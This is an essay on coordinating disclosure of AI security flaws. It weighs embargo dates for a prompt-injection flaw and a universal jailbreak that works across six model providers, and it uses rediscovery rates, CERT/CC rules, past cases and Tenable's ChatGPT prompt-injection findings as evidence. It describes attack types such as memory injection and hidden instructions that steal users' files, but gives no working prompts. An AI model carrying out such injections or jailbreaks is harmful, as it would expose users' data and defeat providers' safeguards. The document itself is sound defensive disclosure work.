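Another simplification is that a defence either works or doesn't. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to use A as the finder reported it, but a smaller share of attempts with a variant. Publishing the details would help attackers design variants, so *H*<sub>A</sub> could be negative, meaning that users affected by A gain from a delay. That would be a reason to keep A private until the provider improves the filter, but it wouldn't justify tying A to B's date, because it has nothing to do with B.

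The finder has to guess *p* and is not neutral. Someone who wants a joint paper can always imagine a way that A might lead to B. Thresholds help because the finder only has to decide whether *p* is above 1% or above 40%, and a colleague can check that judgement by reading the draft about A.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

For some software flaws, even an estimate of one rediscovery a month is now too low. In April 2026, Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop that let anyone buy things for free. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder. That is ten more reports in the 42 days after the first, or about one every four days. At that rate, there is a 96% chance that someone else finds a flaw within 14 days, so someone else would almost certainly find flaw A before its defence was ready.

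Anand picked this case to make a point, and a typical flaw probably attracts fewer reports. But the company could count only the people who reported the flaw, and Anand asks how many others found it and stayed quiet.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports across a whole bounty programme at 15 times the 2023 level. If the total number of reports also grew fifteenfold, any given report is no more likely to be a duplicate than it was in 2023. The average report has also become three times as long, because people use AI agents to write reports as well as to find flaws.

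Neither figure measures how many duplicate reports arrive while a flaw is still secret. Better evidence comes from maintainers on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. He works on cryptography at Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, so he sees such reports first-hand, but he gave no numbers.

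Lang was supporting a suggestion by another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Alan Coopersmith later told the list that developers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, seemed to agree.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) argues against embargoes for flaws found with public language models. Keeping a flaw secret takes work that can delay the patch, and the flaw may not be secret anyway, because a hostile user of the same model may already have found it. Bachmeyer concludes that maintainers would do better to refuse the embargo and fix the flaw quickly in public.

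An account called ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers, and that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had reported a dozen or so flaws to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence against a very high rate of duplicates. If one report in five were a duplicate, 12 reports would include no duplicates about 7% of the time. But Bachmeyer pointed out that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so silence doesn't mean a report was new. He also suspected the account of promoting a product, and trusted Lang, who deals with the reports.

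Bachmeyer's argument is much weaker for a hosted AI system. Open-source maintainers normally work in public, so an embargo forces them to change how they work. An AI company already changes its own filters in private, so secrecy causes little delay.

Anthropic and Project Zero both gave rediscovery as a reason for their shorter deadlines. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a post in which Anthropic says it is seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months. Anthropic doesn't give the rate. Its public dashboard doesn't show it either, because real flaws that someone else had already reported are counted among the valid findings, without a separate total.

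Project Zero reasons similarly and concludes that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. It still sees some short-term value in secrecy. The vendors it consulted worried most that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their repairs.

Both teams find enough flaws to notice duplicates, so their claims deserve some weight. But Anthropic and Google build the models they credit with the change, and neither has published figures that would let an outsider estimate *r*. Overall, the evidence shows that many finders sometimes discover the same software flaw within weeks, but it doesn't show what share of flaws this applies to.

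### Applying this to jailbreaks

All of this evidence is about ordinary software bugs. The comparable figure for jailbreaks would be how many independent reports of the same technique a provider receives before publication. Anthropic could collect this figure through its programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, since anyone may submit one.

Private test results would be a poor substitute. Anthropic gave government testers models without any safeguards, documents about how the safeguards work, a list of known vulnerabilities and direct access to classifier scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Most attackers have none of this, so the speed at which such testers find a jailbreak probably overstates how fast an outsider would find it.

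*r* is harder to define for jailbreaks than for bugs. Two people who search the same code with the same tool may well find the same bug, but there are many ways to get past a model's safeguards, so two people trying to do that are less likely to find the same technique. However, an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon can use any jailbreak that produces them, not only flaw B.

Suppose there are 50 such jailbreaks, and outsiders find each one once in ten years on average. During a 106-day wait, there is a 3% chance that someone finds flaw B itself, but a 77% chance that someone finds at least one of the 50. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models, which suggests that the 77% figure is sometimes more relevant.

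The availability of substitutes for B affects both *r* and *H*<sub>B</sub>. If substitutes are plentiful, publishing B does less harm because attackers could soon get most of the same information elsewhere. If B is the only known technique that works on all six models, publishing it could do great harm, and secrecy is worth keeping because rediscovery is unlikely. Before agreeing to a long embargo, the finder should therefore try a few public techniques on the same models, which takes less effort than estimating a rate.

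Judging by Lang's duplicates, people who use the same language model to look for software bugs find the same ones. It isn't known whether this also happens with jailbreaks, but a finder who uses a model to look for them should be more cautious about relying on secrecy, because other people can run the same model with the same aim.

### More companies, more leaks

A leak can also end the secrecy. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the chance of an embargo failing "grows dramatically" with each party added, and advises finders and vendors to consider shorter embargoes for larger cases. Vendors could sign binding agreements to keep quiet, but CERT/CC says getting everyone to sign often isn't feasible.

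CERT/CC gives no figures, but suppose for illustration that each company has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% with one company, 11% with six, and 13% with seven. The risk here grows roughly in proportion to the number of companies. It would grow faster if each company passed the details on to suppliers and customers.

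If a leak of either flaw ends the embargo on both, adding A to B's embargo raises the risk for B only from 11% to 13%, but raises the risk for A from 2% to 13%. A's risk rises more because its secrecy would now depend on six companies that have nothing to do with it. Joint terms can turn a leak of one flaw into publication of both, as happened with Dirty Frag. The finder can avoid most of this added risk by telling each company only about its own flaw and agreeing that a leak of B doesn't release A.

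CERT/CC's advice to shorten large embargoes is hard to follow for flaw B, because a larger group is also more likely to contain a slow company. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* partly addresses this by allowing participants to end an embargo once enough vendors have a fix, even if others aren't ready. CERT/CC says it has no solid formula for "enough", but suggests considering the vendors' market share, how the fix reaches users, and the possible effect on public safety.

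When a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic is more cautious and aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. That is the safer aim for a jailbreak, because even if five large providers have a defence, attackers can switch to a sixth that lacks one and has few customers but an equally capable model. Market share is a good guide to when to disclose if each fix protects the vendor's own customers.

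None of this is a reason to delay disclosing A, and a joint embargo can make it harder for the finder to react to news about A. When a vendor receives a second report of an embargoed flaw, CERT/CC advises the vendor to check that the report is independent, then reconsider the embargo and perhaps speed up the fix and publication. If such a report about A arrives on day 40, a finder with separate embargoes can agree on a new date with one company, but a finder with a joint embargo first has to ask six others.

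One silent company could cause a similar delay. CERT/CC treats a vendor as unresponsive if it has been silent for at least two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If no date was set, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. If the joint embargo runs "until B is ready", with no fixed date, one provider that stops replying could delay A's disclosure for six weeks before the others felt free to proceed.

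### FragAttacks and the Intel processor flaws

Researchers faced similar choices before language models sped up the search for bugs. In May 2021 Mathy Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a set of 12 Wi-Fi flaws. Three were in the design of the Wi-Fi standard, so they affected most devices. The others were programming mistakes in particular products. Vanhoef thought the programming mistakes were the greater worry in practice, because several were trivial to exploit while the design flaws were hard to abuse. All 12 stayed under one embargo for about nine months. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry body, supervised the embargo with ICASI, through which technology companies coordinated their responses to security problems.

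This resembles the swapped version of the worked case. A programming mistake in one product is usually quicker to repair than a flaw in a standard, so disclosure of the programming mistakes, which were more dangerous, probably had to wait for the design flaws. There was good reason to disclose them together, since many of the flaws involved the same Wi-Fi features, which split large packets of data and combine small ones, and details of the mistakes would have pointed attackers towards the design flaws.

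Some fixes came out before publication. Vanhoef had planned to publish on 9 March 2021, but the participants postponed the date about a week beforehand. Microsoft had already committed to releasing some fixes that day, and Vanhoef agreed that it could release them without describing the flaws. Windows users therefore had those fixes 63 days before he published on 11 May. He accepted the risk that someone would work out the flaws from the fixes because he thought the extra time for other vendors was worth more. Taking that risk was sensible in 2021, but it would be unwise if attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour.

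Intel and several groups of researchers instead split the disclosure of Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), a family of processor flaws that let one program read data another program was using. They published the main MDS flaws on 14 May 2019 but kept a related flaw, TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA), private until 12 November, 182 days later. VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, says it had reported TAA to Intel with the others in September 2018 and that Intel overlooked the code demonstrating it. VUSec withheld TAA in May at Intel's request.

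Splitting the disclosure gave users fixes for the main flaws six months sooner than a joint date in November would have. But it misled some of them. The May fixes only partly dealt with the problems VUSec had reported, and TAA affected newer Intel processors with built-in protection against MDS. An administrator who had bought those processors to be safe had no way of knowing they were still vulnerable, while anyone who studied the published flaws had a good idea of where to look for more.

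If other people rediscover a flaw once a year on average, it has a 61% chance of staying secret for 182 days and about a 48% chance for nine months. If they rediscover it once a month on average, both chances are below 1%. Intel's processors and the Wi-Fi standard were slow to change, so the people involved had few quick alternatives. The provider of a hosted assistant has one, since it can have A's defence working on day 14 whichever publication date the finder chooses. If the finder publishes A first, the provider can claim protection against A only, not against prompt injection or jailbreaks in general, and so avoid misleading its users as Intel did.

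## Ways to combine some steps and separate others

Researchers settled the terms of the FragAttacks and Intel disclosures case by case. Vultron, CERT/CC's protocol for disclosures that involve several parties, includes general rules for joining and dividing cases. These rules don't address two separate AI flaws, but few published rules come closer.

### Merging and splitting cases

CERT/CC's *Case Splitting and Merging* gives an example of splitting a case and one of merging cases. In the merging example, two finders report flaws in two products to two vendors, and each pair agrees on an embargo. They then discover that both flaws come from a library that the products share. The participants should propose a new embargo for the merged case. If nobody proposes one, or they can't agree, the embargo ends on the earliest date that any of them had already accepted.

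That default would be dangerous for flaws A and B. If A's embargo ends on day 14 and B's on day 120, merging them without a new agreement ends both embargoes on day 14, when at least one provider has no defence against B. A finder who wants to merge the cases should first get everyone to accept the later date.

Participants might divide a case in two when a flaw affects a library used by both online services and industrial equipment, because the online services can deploy a fix quickly while the equipment makers may need much longer to get one to their customers. Each new case should keep the existing embargo, and a group that renegotiates should normally choose a later date. If one group needs an earlier date, it must consider whether publishing would reveal the flaw in the other group's products. It must also tell the other group about any change it agrees to.

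In this example, publishing early would probably reveal the flaw, because both groups share it. An attacker who reads that the library is vulnerable in online services only has to check what else contains the library. For this reason, CERT/CC thinks it is often better not to split a case, and suggests that participants who do split one consider bringing in a coordinator.

Both examples concern one flaw in several products, so applying the rules to A and B is an inference. The advice against splitting is convincing for flaw B alone, because if one of the six models has open weights, publishing the jailbreak for the five hosted models would also give attackers a technique for the sixth. The advice is weak for A and B together unless they are linked, because otherwise publishing A reveals nothing about B.

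The defaults also favour opening two cases on day 1. If the finder opens a joint case with an embargo until day 120 and later splits it, A keeps the day 120 embargo, and A's provider has to consult six unrelated companies before publishing sooner. If the finder opens two cases and later discovers a link, the participants can still merge them, as long as they agree on a date.

CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends starting with a small group. The finder could agree on terms for flaw B with one provider, then offer the same terms to the other five and send each the report once it accepts. If participants propose different dates, they should accept the earliest immediately and treat the others as possible extensions. If one provider proposes 30 days and another 120, the embargo initially lasts 30 days, and a provider that finishes early may publish on day 30 unless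 the group extends it. The finder should settle the extension before sending the working details to all six.

CERT/CC also lets participants delay telling a company whose policy is to publish early. If an embargo has three weeks left and a vendor publishes within seven days of any report, participants can wait two weeks before telling that vendor. This is a poor solution for a jailbreak, because the last company told would probably have no defence on publication day, and attackers could switch to its model.

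### One channel with separate deadlines

A finder can send several flaws through one contact and still give each its own disclosure date. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's recent reports, lists two that the team sent Apple on 30 October 2026, one about macOS Frameworks and one about Image Frameworks. Each has its own entry and reference number. Both have a deadline of 28 January 2027, but only because the team reported them on the same day. Under the November policy, Silvanovich will publish a flaw's details early if the vendor asks, so Apple could request early publication of one without affecting the other.

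This arrangement works well when one provider has both flaws, because the same staff see both reports and may notice a link that the finder missed. However, the staff might merge the reports into one ticket and delay the quick repair until the slow one is ready. The finder can make this less likely by writing two reports that refer to each other and asking for a separate reference number for each.

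The provider's publication rules can also disrupt the finder's plan. Google will automatically publish reports for which its main bounty programme pays $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted on 1 December 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after issuing the reward. If flaw A were in a Google product and earned that much, the report could become public on day 44, even if the finder wanted to keep it private until day 120. Google lets finders propose edits before publication, so a finder with a linked flaw could ask to remove the parts that might reveal it. Mentioning the link when reporting A would be safer than relying on later edits.

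### Separate reports and a joint article

*HackedGPT*, an article published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, described seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT. Tenable had raised at least four of the issues with OpenAI separately or at different times, and gave each of the four its own advisory, although the single article looks like a bundled disclosure. The severity ratings come from Tenable's public list.

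| Issue | Severity | First recorded contact | Fix listed in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of a link-safety check | Medium | 10 December 2024 | None |
| Injection into stored memories | Medium | 23 December 2024 | None |
| Tampering with search results | Medium | 23 December 2024 | None |
| Prompt injection through a web link | High | 15 April 2025 | Yes |

The most severe of the four vulnerabilities was the last that Tenable reported and the only one whose advisory describes a fix. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes changes that OpenAI made to the website, while *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution.

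Tenable numbers its advisories within each year, and the three medium-severity ones are numbers 6, 11 and 12 of more than 50 for 2025. So Tenable probably published them months before the article instead of holding them for it. If Tenable had saved everything for one publication, the first issue would have stayed private for about 11 months.

Other people were also looking at the same features. Tenable (2025) acknowledges similar research on the link-safety bypass, published after Tenable's first report but before its advisory. It also cites a Guardian article related to the search flaw, dated 24 December 2024, the day after Tenable first asked OpenAI for a security contact. Two cases in one product are too few to estimate a rate of rediscovery, but they are evidence that secrecy can fail for prompt injections as well as for ordinary bugs.

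The joint article was useful because it explained how Tenable combined the issues into complete attacks, including ones that stole private information. Several medium-severity flaws could therefore do more harm together than their separate ratings suggested. But the article also confirmed that several of the flaws and attacks still worked in GPT-5, then the newest model. An attacker might have worked out the same attacks from the advisories, but the article made that unnecessary. A finder who copies this arrangement should publish the combined attacks only after the provider has fixed enough of the flaws to stop those attacks from working.

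Tenable groups ordinary software flaws by product. In 2026 it wrote one critical advisory for six flaws in Gladinet's Triofox software, but separate advisories for the same type of redirection flaw in Amazon's and Microsoft's sign-in services. This is a reasonable way to organise advisories, but for flaw B, six separate advisories would need the same publication date.

### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

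Project Zero separates the news that a flaw exists from the explanation of how it works. Its notices give the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Willis promised in 2025 that the notices would include no technical details, exploit code or other information likely to help someone find the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change.

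The notices are for companies that build products on someone else's software. A phone maker that learns of a flaw in a chip driver can ask the supplier about it and prepare to ship the fix. Willis conceded that if no other companies build on a vendor's software, a notice might bring the vendor only unwelcome attention for a flaw that nobody else could fix. A notice about flaw A would therefore help mainly if A were in an open-source agent that other companies include in their products.

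Project Zero argues that such a notice gives attackers almost nothing. In the team's example, hearing that someone has reported a flaw in Android's media server doesn't help an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. The argument also applies to a notice that one model has a jailbreak, since attackers already assume that. But attackers would learn more from a notice that one technique works on the models of six named companies. They would know that a common technique exists and that a search for it could succeed. For flaw B, the finder should leave the number of affected companies out of any early notice, or not issue one.

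A notice is also riskier when outsiders can see the repair. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody labels it a security fix. Anyone who knows the product and the report date could look for suspicious changes soon afterwards.

Withholding the details also hinders defenders. When Project Zero began delaying technical details in 2021, Willis (2021) admitted that defenders would find it harder to assess their own risk, test patches, find variants and write rules to detect attacks. A bare notice about A would create the same difficulties for companies that run similar assistants.

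### Publishing part of the evidence

A finder may need to prove a claim without giving everyone the means to repeat the attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) divides its evidence about weaknesses in language models into two sets. The public set contains the test protocol, scoring rules, summary figures and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which Schwarz shares with affected providers and, in confidence, with peer reviewers.

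Schwarz also offers those two groups a cryptographic commitment, which lets them confirm later that nobody has altered the restricted files. A common way to make one uses a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short string. In practice, nobody can find two different files that give the same string. The finder takes the evidence *m* and a long random number *r*, and calculates

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

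The finder can publish *c* on day 1 without revealing the evidence. After the embargo, the finder releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*. The random number matters because many jailbreaks are short. Without it, an attacker could guess the wording, hash each guess and see whether the result matches *c*.

Publishing *c* proves that the finder had the evidence by a certain date. This removes one reason to rush out a paper, the fear that someone else will claim the discovery first. Publishing *c* doesn't prove that the technique works, or that it works on six models. A dishonest finder could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the one that turned out right.

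Someone who finds two flaws, A and B, should make a separate commitment for each. If both are in one archive with one commitment, nobody can check the evidence for A on day 14 without also seeing B. With separate commitments, the finder can publish A in full and keep B's evidence sealed until day 120.

Removing the exact wording may not make the public version safe. A software exploit often depends on particular code, but a jailbreak may consist mostly of an idea that an attacker can put into new words. Schwarz replaced the most usable parts of the models' dangerous outputs with placeholders but kept their structure, because that was what he wanted to show. For flaw B, a description of the structure might be all an attacker needs. Before publishing, the finder could ask a colleague to try to rebuild the jailbreak from the public version alone.

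### Variants of a flaw already reported

Until November 2026, Project Zero's policy was to add the details of any variant of a flaw it had already reported to the older report, without setting a new deadline. If the team found a variant on day 80 of a 90-day embargo, the vendor had ten days to deal with it. If the older report was already public, the variant became public as soon as the team added it.

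Silvanovich dropped this rule along with most other special cases, so a variant now gets the same number of days as any other flaw. The team wants a policy that it and vendors can automate, but somebody has to judge whether a new finding is a variant. Tenable similarly wrote a new advisory when it bypassed a patch in Delta Electronics' DIAView software, instead of adding the bypass to the advisory about the original flaw.

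For jailbreaks, the old rule had one clear advantage, which was that it gave a flaw and its variants the same publication date. Suppose the finder discovers on day 100 that a reworded version of flaw B gets past the new defences. If the variant gets its own 120 days, its embargo lasts until day 220, but publishing B on day 120 will show attackers where to look for it. The two therefore need one date. Under the old rule that date would be day 120, which leaves the providers only 20 days to defend against the variant.

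Moving both disclosures to a later date is safer, but the delays could continue indefinitely, because jailbreaks often have many variants and a provider could ask for more time whenever someone finds another. The finder could allow one extension of fixed length, then publish a general description that omits the wording of any variant that still works. A variant that readers couldn't derive from B's description can have its own deadline.

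### Who could coordinate six providers

A single finder will struggle to run separate embargoes, notices and extensions with seven companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the companies' forms accept reports only about their own products. It also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

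| Route | What it accepts now | What it does across providers | Main limit for flaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Contacts vendors and helps set dates | Developers may not respond |
| FLARE-AI | Almost any AI flaw or incident | Sends one report to recipients the finder picks | Doesn't negotiate an embargo |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreak data from member companies | Lets members share data and defences | Reaches only members |
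| Proposed clearinghouse | Nothing yet | Would notify all affected developers together | Doesn't exist |

CERT/CC is the only one of the four that both takes reports from outsiders and negotiates dates. Its form has 13 required fields and lets finders stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allow. Anonymity matters for jailbreaks because testing a model for harmful answers can break its developer's usage policy, and a finder with flaw B has run such tests on six companies' models. The US agency CISA also runs a form for any system, but Longpre and colleagues classify it as a form for security incidents, and flaws A and B don't become incidents until somebody uses them.

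FLARE-AI reduces the work of sending the same report many times. The finder answers six to 30 questions, and the tool produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can then choose to send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases, or just download it. The tool stores nothing by default. Its designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations but have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

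FLARE-AI's automatic distribution list is also a risk for an embargoed flaw. When a report names a model, the tool adds the relevant recipients, which can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. The finder should check the list before sending flaw B. Each flaw also needs its own report, or A's provider will receive the jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has published or soon will, so with most other recipients the finder has to write the embargo date in the description.

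The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has arranged an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. A finder could report B to one member and ask it to tell the others, but would then depend on a company with competitive reasons to stay quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

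The independent grader that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also act as a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. Developers could also use it to share examples for training classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would suit flaw B well, because one organisation could see all six providers' progress and set one date.

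Project Zero's experience is a reason for caution. The team refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Some of that experience concerns sharing with organisations that only use the affected software, whereas a clearinghouse would mostly tell companies that have to build a defence. Reports could still leak, though, and a store of working jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by not keeping reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and coordinates fixes would have to keep reports for at least a few months.

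### When a contract blocks the second report

A non-disclosure agreement can stop the finder from telling the next provider. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". In OpenAI's programme, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms leave it unclear whether someone who reports a universal jailbreak to one company may report it to another.

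For flaw B, this could be worse than leaking a minor detail. The first provider would fix its own model, but the other five might never hear about the technique. An attacker who discovered it independently could then use it on any of those five.

Before accepting such terms, the finder should ask for written permission to tell other affected developers and a coordinator. If the company refuses, the finder can report to the others first, though the agreement may still limit what the finder can tell those companies afterwards. Alternatively, the finder can use a channel without the restriction, such as Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 if the jailbreak helps with cyberattacks.

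A combined report can also extend the restriction to an unrelated flaw. If the finder submits A and B in one document through a bounty programme whose contract covers everything in a submission, the contract may prevent publication of A as well. Even if A's provider had its defence ready on day 14 and was happy to see the details published, the finder would need permission from a different company.

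Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep these agreements but limit what they restrict. Companies could still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Finders could also report to governments and other affected developers. Those terms would let the finder coordinate B across six companies without making the jailbreak public.

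### Legal duties to report

A provider can't use an embargo to escape a legal duty to report flaws. CERT/CC notes that the law requires some participants to share known flaws with government agencies, which may not be bound by the embargo. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a narrower duty that starts on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available.

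The Act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, with no general exemption for AI. It also covers remote processing that a product needs to work. The Act would normally cover an assistant that people install on a phone, including the servers behind it if the manufacturer designed them or had them designed. It may not cover a service that people use only through a website.

A finder's private report doesn't trigger the 24-hour notification duty, which depends on reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. An ordinary embargo on A or B can therefore continue. But if attackers start exploiting A on day 5, its provider must notify the authorities, whatever it has promised the finder, and must also inform affected users. The authorities don't have to publish the details, and a national team may delay passing them to its counterparts in other countries while coordinated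 disclosure is under way.

Flaw A fits the Act's idea of exploitation better than flaw B. The definition involves a malicious actor exploiting a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, as when an attacker uses hidden instructions to steal a user's files. With a jailbreak like B, the attacker may be a paying customer using their own account, and it is unclear whether that counts as exploitation. Either way, the finder should make sure the terms for B don't expire because A's provider has made a legally required report.

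### Deciding what to do with flaws A and B

On day 1, the finder sends the report on A to its provider and the report on B to the six affected providers or to CERT/CC, after checking for contract terms that would block any of these reports. The two reports are separate even if one company has both flaws. The finder can send them before knowing whether A and B are linked, because a private report to the company responsible for a flaw reveals nothing to the public.

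The finder then checks whether wording or an idea in the draft about A would help someone find B, and whether an outsider could learn the same thing by studying A's repair. A colleague who knows nothing about B can help judge the draft, and the provider can judge the repair. Next, the finder compares the chance that A reveals B with the threshold from the delay model. When B is the more severe flaw, that threshold was about 1% for a hosted assistant and 40% for software that users install.

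Each flaw gets its own deadline. For A, the finder could set a 30-day deadline and agree to publish sooner if the defence is ready, which in this case means day 14. Nobody knows on day 1 that B will take 120 days, so the finder should ask all six providers for estimates, agree on a provisional date with them, and check progress every 30 days. At each check, the providers should say what they have deployed and which versions of the jailbreak it stops. If five are ready by day 40, the finder can concentrate on the sixth and ask it for a temporary defence.

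One provider may refuse to fix B because it doesn't regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. When a vendor says it won't patch a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. Doing that with B would expose the other five providers before they had finished fixing it, and leave the refusing provider's model open to a published technique. A better response is to tell the refusing provider that the date applies to it too, involve a coordinator, and keep the working prompt out of the eventual paper.

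If the flaws are unlinked, the notice about A on day 14 can fully explain A without mentioning B. It should name the product, give the severity score and the scale, state when the defence began working, and tell users how to check whether an attacker took their files.

If the two flaws are linked, the notice about the first has to leave out the technique, and the finder should also be careful about dates. If the notice gives day 14 as the date a defence was in place but day 120 as the date for publishing details, readers would wonder what else needs protecting. Project Zero can list a deadline beside every flaw without revealing anything about the others, because the same rule sets them all. The finder could promise the details "after further testing" only if someone really is testing. Otherwise it is better to give no publication date.

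| Step | A and B unlinked | A and B linked |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| A's defence, hosted assistant | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Notice about A | Day 14, with full details | Day 14, without the technique |
| Full details of A | Day 14 | Day 120 |
| Details of B | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| If A leaks | Publish advice on A | Also warn B's six providers |
| If B leaks | Leave A's date alone | Decide again whether A can stay private |

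A's provider has to cooperate in the linked case, but it doesn't need to know what B is. The finder or a coordinator can explain that A's details would expose another flaw and ask the provider to withhold them. CERT/CC suggests using a coordinator as a trusted third party for this kind of dependency between cases. The provider may reasonably want evidence that the other flaw exists, and the coordinator can confirm that it does without describing it.

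The choice is hardest when the linked flaw A is in software that users install, because the patch itself may reveal B. Holding back the patch until day 120 would leave A's users exposed for 106 days. The finder could instead ask B's six providers to put up a crude defence before day 14, even one that blocks some harmless requests, and replace it later. If the providers can't, the finder has to compare the harms again, counting the exposure of A's users as well as the delay in publishing the details.

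The participants should plan for a leak when they agree on the dates. The plan needs a contact at each company who can act at night or on weekends, and it should distinguish a rumour from a working technique. If someone posts on day 50 that a jailbreak affects several companies, the providers can speed up their work without confirming anything. If someone posts the working prompt, the providers can block accounts that use it and restrict the affected features while they finish their classifiers. Silvanovich reserves the right to publish a flaw's details once others have done so, but leaves the decision to the team's discretion. The finder should have the same discretion with B, because a leak that covers three of the six models doesn't justify publishing evidence that the technique works on the other three.
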